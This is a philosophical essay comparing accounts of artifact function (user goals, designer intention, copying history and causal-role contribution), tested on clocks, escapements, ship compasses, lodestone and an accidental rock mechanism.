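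Not everything the clock does that helps her is one of its functions. If the clock fell off its shelf and knocked out a burglar, stopping burglars would not become its function. Nahas separates such cases by whether the person's goal explains why the object was there. A soldier wears a helmet to stay alive, so that goal explains why the helmet was there to stop a bullet. It does not explain why he had a Bible in his pocket, even if the Bible stopped a bullet too. A sheet of metal he picked up on the battlefield as a shield would have the function of stopping bullets, though nobody made it for that. This account seems better than Boorse's treatment of the Bible, which depended on how regularly it stopped bullets, because a helmet has its function even if the soldier wears it only once.

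A clock that nobody reads, in a locked attic, is a harder problem for this answer. Nahas holds that a thing has a function only in the context of someone's activity, and admits that it is unclear when an activity ends, since a carpenter may put a hammer down for a moment or put it away for the night. He suggests that past or possible activities are usually enough, because we can explain why a workshop contains hammers by the work that people could do with them. The attic clock could then have the function of telling the time because someone could read it. But someone could also use it as a doorstop, so it would have that function too. Nahas accepts that an object's possible functions are open-ended, and thinks that none of them is *the* function until we say whose activity we have in mind. Even so, most people would call it an unused clock rather than an unused doorstop.

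### What the maker intended

An obvious way to tell the clock from the doorstop is to ask what its maker intended. Rosenblueth and colleagues denied that a clock's performance is purposeful but granted that engineers design it with a purpose. If the designer's purpose determines the function, the clock in the attic is still for telling the time, and so is a clock that has stopped.

Intention alone can't give an object a function. If a man paints wheels and hands on a board and intends it to tell the time, it has no more of that function than any other painted board, though he might say that it was meant to have it. Intention doesn't seem necessary either, because someone can hammer in tent pegs with a stone that nobody made. Nahas points out that the line between finding a tool and making one is blurred. A walking stick may start as a fallen branch, and it is hard to say whether it becomes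 a designed object when its owner trims it or when he adds a grip.

Nahas adopts Boorse's explanation that we ask designers what things are for because we want to know what, say, a part of our car is good for, and the designer usually knows best. On this view, the designer's intention is evidence of how we could use the part. Nahas adds that making something is also an activity with a goal. A screwdriver can therefore have one function in its maker's activity and another in the activity of someone opening a tin of paint, and neither function has priority in general.

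Miettinen (2008), in *Design*, describes a case that is hard to explain if function depends on successful use. During product development, a whole type of device may turn out never to work, but its parts still have functions. Suppose an inventor builds a clock with a new kind of escapement that always jams. A colleague can say what the escapement is for and why it fails, although no escapement of this kind has ever regulated anything.

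Miettinen thinks we can explain the part's function without appealing to the inventor's intention. On this view, a design is the rationale that connects the parts with the whole, and someone can grasp it without concluding that anybody thought of it. Miettinen says Cold War intelligence analysts studied Soviet missile defences this way, and applies the same method to organs. A mule's gonads, for instance, would have the function of reproduction although mules are sterile. Miettinen thinks theories based on past or present success cannot allow this. The mule is a fairly weak example, because supporters of the selected-effect account can reply that it inherited its gonads from horses and donkeys, in which they worked. The new escapement is a better example because it has no working ancestors of its kind.

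Miettinen's test for a design is whether the relations between the parts are rational and economical. But applying this test seems to require knowing what the device is meant to achieve. A mechanism whose wheels always jam is a poor clock, but it might be an economical brake. A dial with twelve numbers shows that the inventor meant to make a clock, because we already know that people want to tell the time. Without a clue like this about people's goals, it is hard to see how the arrangement of the parts could show whether the inventor meant to make a clock or a brake.

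### Copies of earlier clocks

Perhaps a clock is for telling the time because people have kept making clocks to do that. Nahas considers this possibility for knives. A society keeps making knives because they cut, even though a particular knife doesn't stay in existence by cutting or disappear when it goes blunt. Similarly, clockmakers copied the designs that kept good time and dropped the others. An apprentice could copy the shape of an escapement without knowing why it worked, and the copy would still have its function because earlier escapements of that shape had regulated clocks.

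The history of clocks also distinguishes the clock in the attic from a doorstop, since nobody kept making clocks because they hold doors open. And it explains why a broken clock still has the function of telling time, just as the selected-effect account explains why a diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood.

But this account gives an odd result for inventions. When Huygens had the first pendulum clocks built in the 1650s, the clock as a whole could inherit the function of telling the time from older kinds of clock. Its pendulum could not inherit a function in this way, because older clocks had no pendulums. If a function depends on copying, the pendulum in his first clock had no function, however well it kept time, and later pendulums acquired one only because clockmakers copied the first.

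Another problem is that this answer probably still relies on goals. Natural selection can work where nothing has a goal, but clocks don't reproduce. Clockmakers made more of the accurate ones because customers wanted to know the time, and without the customers' goals there would have been no selection. The definition of a clock's function can omit the word "goal", but the history it refers to includes people pursuing goals.

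### The escapement without the user

Cummins's account gives the simplest explanation of the escapement's function. The clock can turn its hands at a steady rate. We explain this capacity partly by the escapement's capacity to let the wheels advance one tooth at a time, so that is the escapement's function. We can identify this function without knowing who made the clock or whether anyone will read it.

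On this account, a thing has a function only as part of a containing system, and that applies to the clock as a whole. The woman's household has the capacity to get her to the station on time, and the clock contributes to that. In an empty house, the escapement would still have its function, but the clock would have none. The function of the whole mechanism can also change with where people put it. Lighthouse keepers once used clockwork to turn the lens around the lamp, not to tell the time, though an escapement might do the same work there as in a kitchen clock.

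Miettinen similarly separates a part's function, which depends on its relations to the other parts of the system that contains it, from the purposes its own parts serve, which depend on their relations to each other. The two may correspond, but Miettinen thinks they are the same only by coincidence. A clock's wheels and escapement together produce steady rotation, but its function in a household depends on someone being able to see the time. If the clock ran perfectly inside a sealed steel box, its parts would still produce steady rotation, but nobody could use it to tell the time.

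The account has the same problem with a broken clock as with a heart too damaged to pump. It implies that an escapement that has lost its pallets, the parts that catch the escape wheel's teeth, no longer has the function of regulating the wheels, so we can't call it defective.

### Testing the answers on the same cases

The four answers differ most clearly when applied to the same objects, including a compass on a ship, a piece of lodestone (naturally magnetic rock) in a cave, and a clock-like mechanism that formed by accident.

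| Object and possible function | A user's goal | The maker's intention | Copying for its effect | Contribution to a capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused clock: telling the time | Only if past or possible use counts | Yes | Yes | Not the clock, but its escapement has a function |
| Broken clock: telling the time | Only if past or possible use counts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accidental clock: telling the time | Only once someone uses it | No | No | Only once someone uses it, but its parts have functions |
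| Gun on a pile of papers: holding them down | Yes | No | No | Yes, as part of the desk's arrangement |
| Compass on a ship: showing north | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lodestone in a cave: showing north | No | No | No | No |

The disagreement about the gun may be mostly verbal. Wright would say that the gun only "functions as" a paperweight, because holding down papers does not explain why it exists. Nahas sees no real difference in this context between functioning as a paperweight and having that function. But both can agree that the manufacturer made the gun to fire bullets and that its owner put it on the desk to stop the papers blowing away. They can also agree that a jammed gun is a bad gun but may be an excellent paperweight, just as, in Nahas's example, a screwdriver may be better at one of its jobs than at another.

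Suppose a splinter of lodestone hangs from a root in the cave and can turn freely. If a draught pushes it aside, it swings back to north according to the same kind of equation as the ship's needle. Yet on all four answers the ship's compass has the function of showing north and the splinter does not, so on those answers this behaviour is not enough for the function. Ackoff's 1971 definition does treat them alike, because it depends only on how a thing behaves, but the function it gives them is to maintain a direction, which is not the same as showing it to anyone. If a lost caver began to steer by the splinter, it would gain the function of showing north without moving any differently, much as Bedau's marble gained a function when people used it as an instrument.

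So a compass needle's function does not come from whatever adaptiveness the needle has. An ordinary wall clock has a function without being adaptive at all. The remaining dispute is whether a function requires someone or something to have a goal, and the accidental clock is the best case for testing that.

Imagine that a landslide on a lifeless planet, which no one ever visits, leaves a stream turning a ring of notched rock. A slab swings above the ring and lets it advance one notch at a time, so that a splinter of stone on the ring goes round at a steady rate. For Cummins, the slab has the function of regulating the ring, because it helps to explain the steady motion just as an escapement helps to explain the motion of a clock's hands. On Miettinen's view, a function does not require a designer, so the slab seems to have the same function, provided that the arrangement is economical. Nahas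 would say that the slab has no function, because there is no agent whose goal it could serve.

Suppose the notches wear down and the ring starts to turn twice as fast. The slab no longer does what it did, but it would be odd to say that it has gone wrong, because nothing on the planet needs the ring to turn steadily. If the same thing happened to the escapement in the kitchen clock, the woman would miss her train. Anyone who thinks that a function requires a standard of failure therefore has a reason to agree with Nahas about the slab. The reason is not conclusive, because the selected-effect account bases such a standard for hearts on their ancestry, without reference to goals. Cummins can also reply that he wanted to explain how the ring keeps a steady rate, and that the slab plays the same part in this whether or not anyone needs to know the time.
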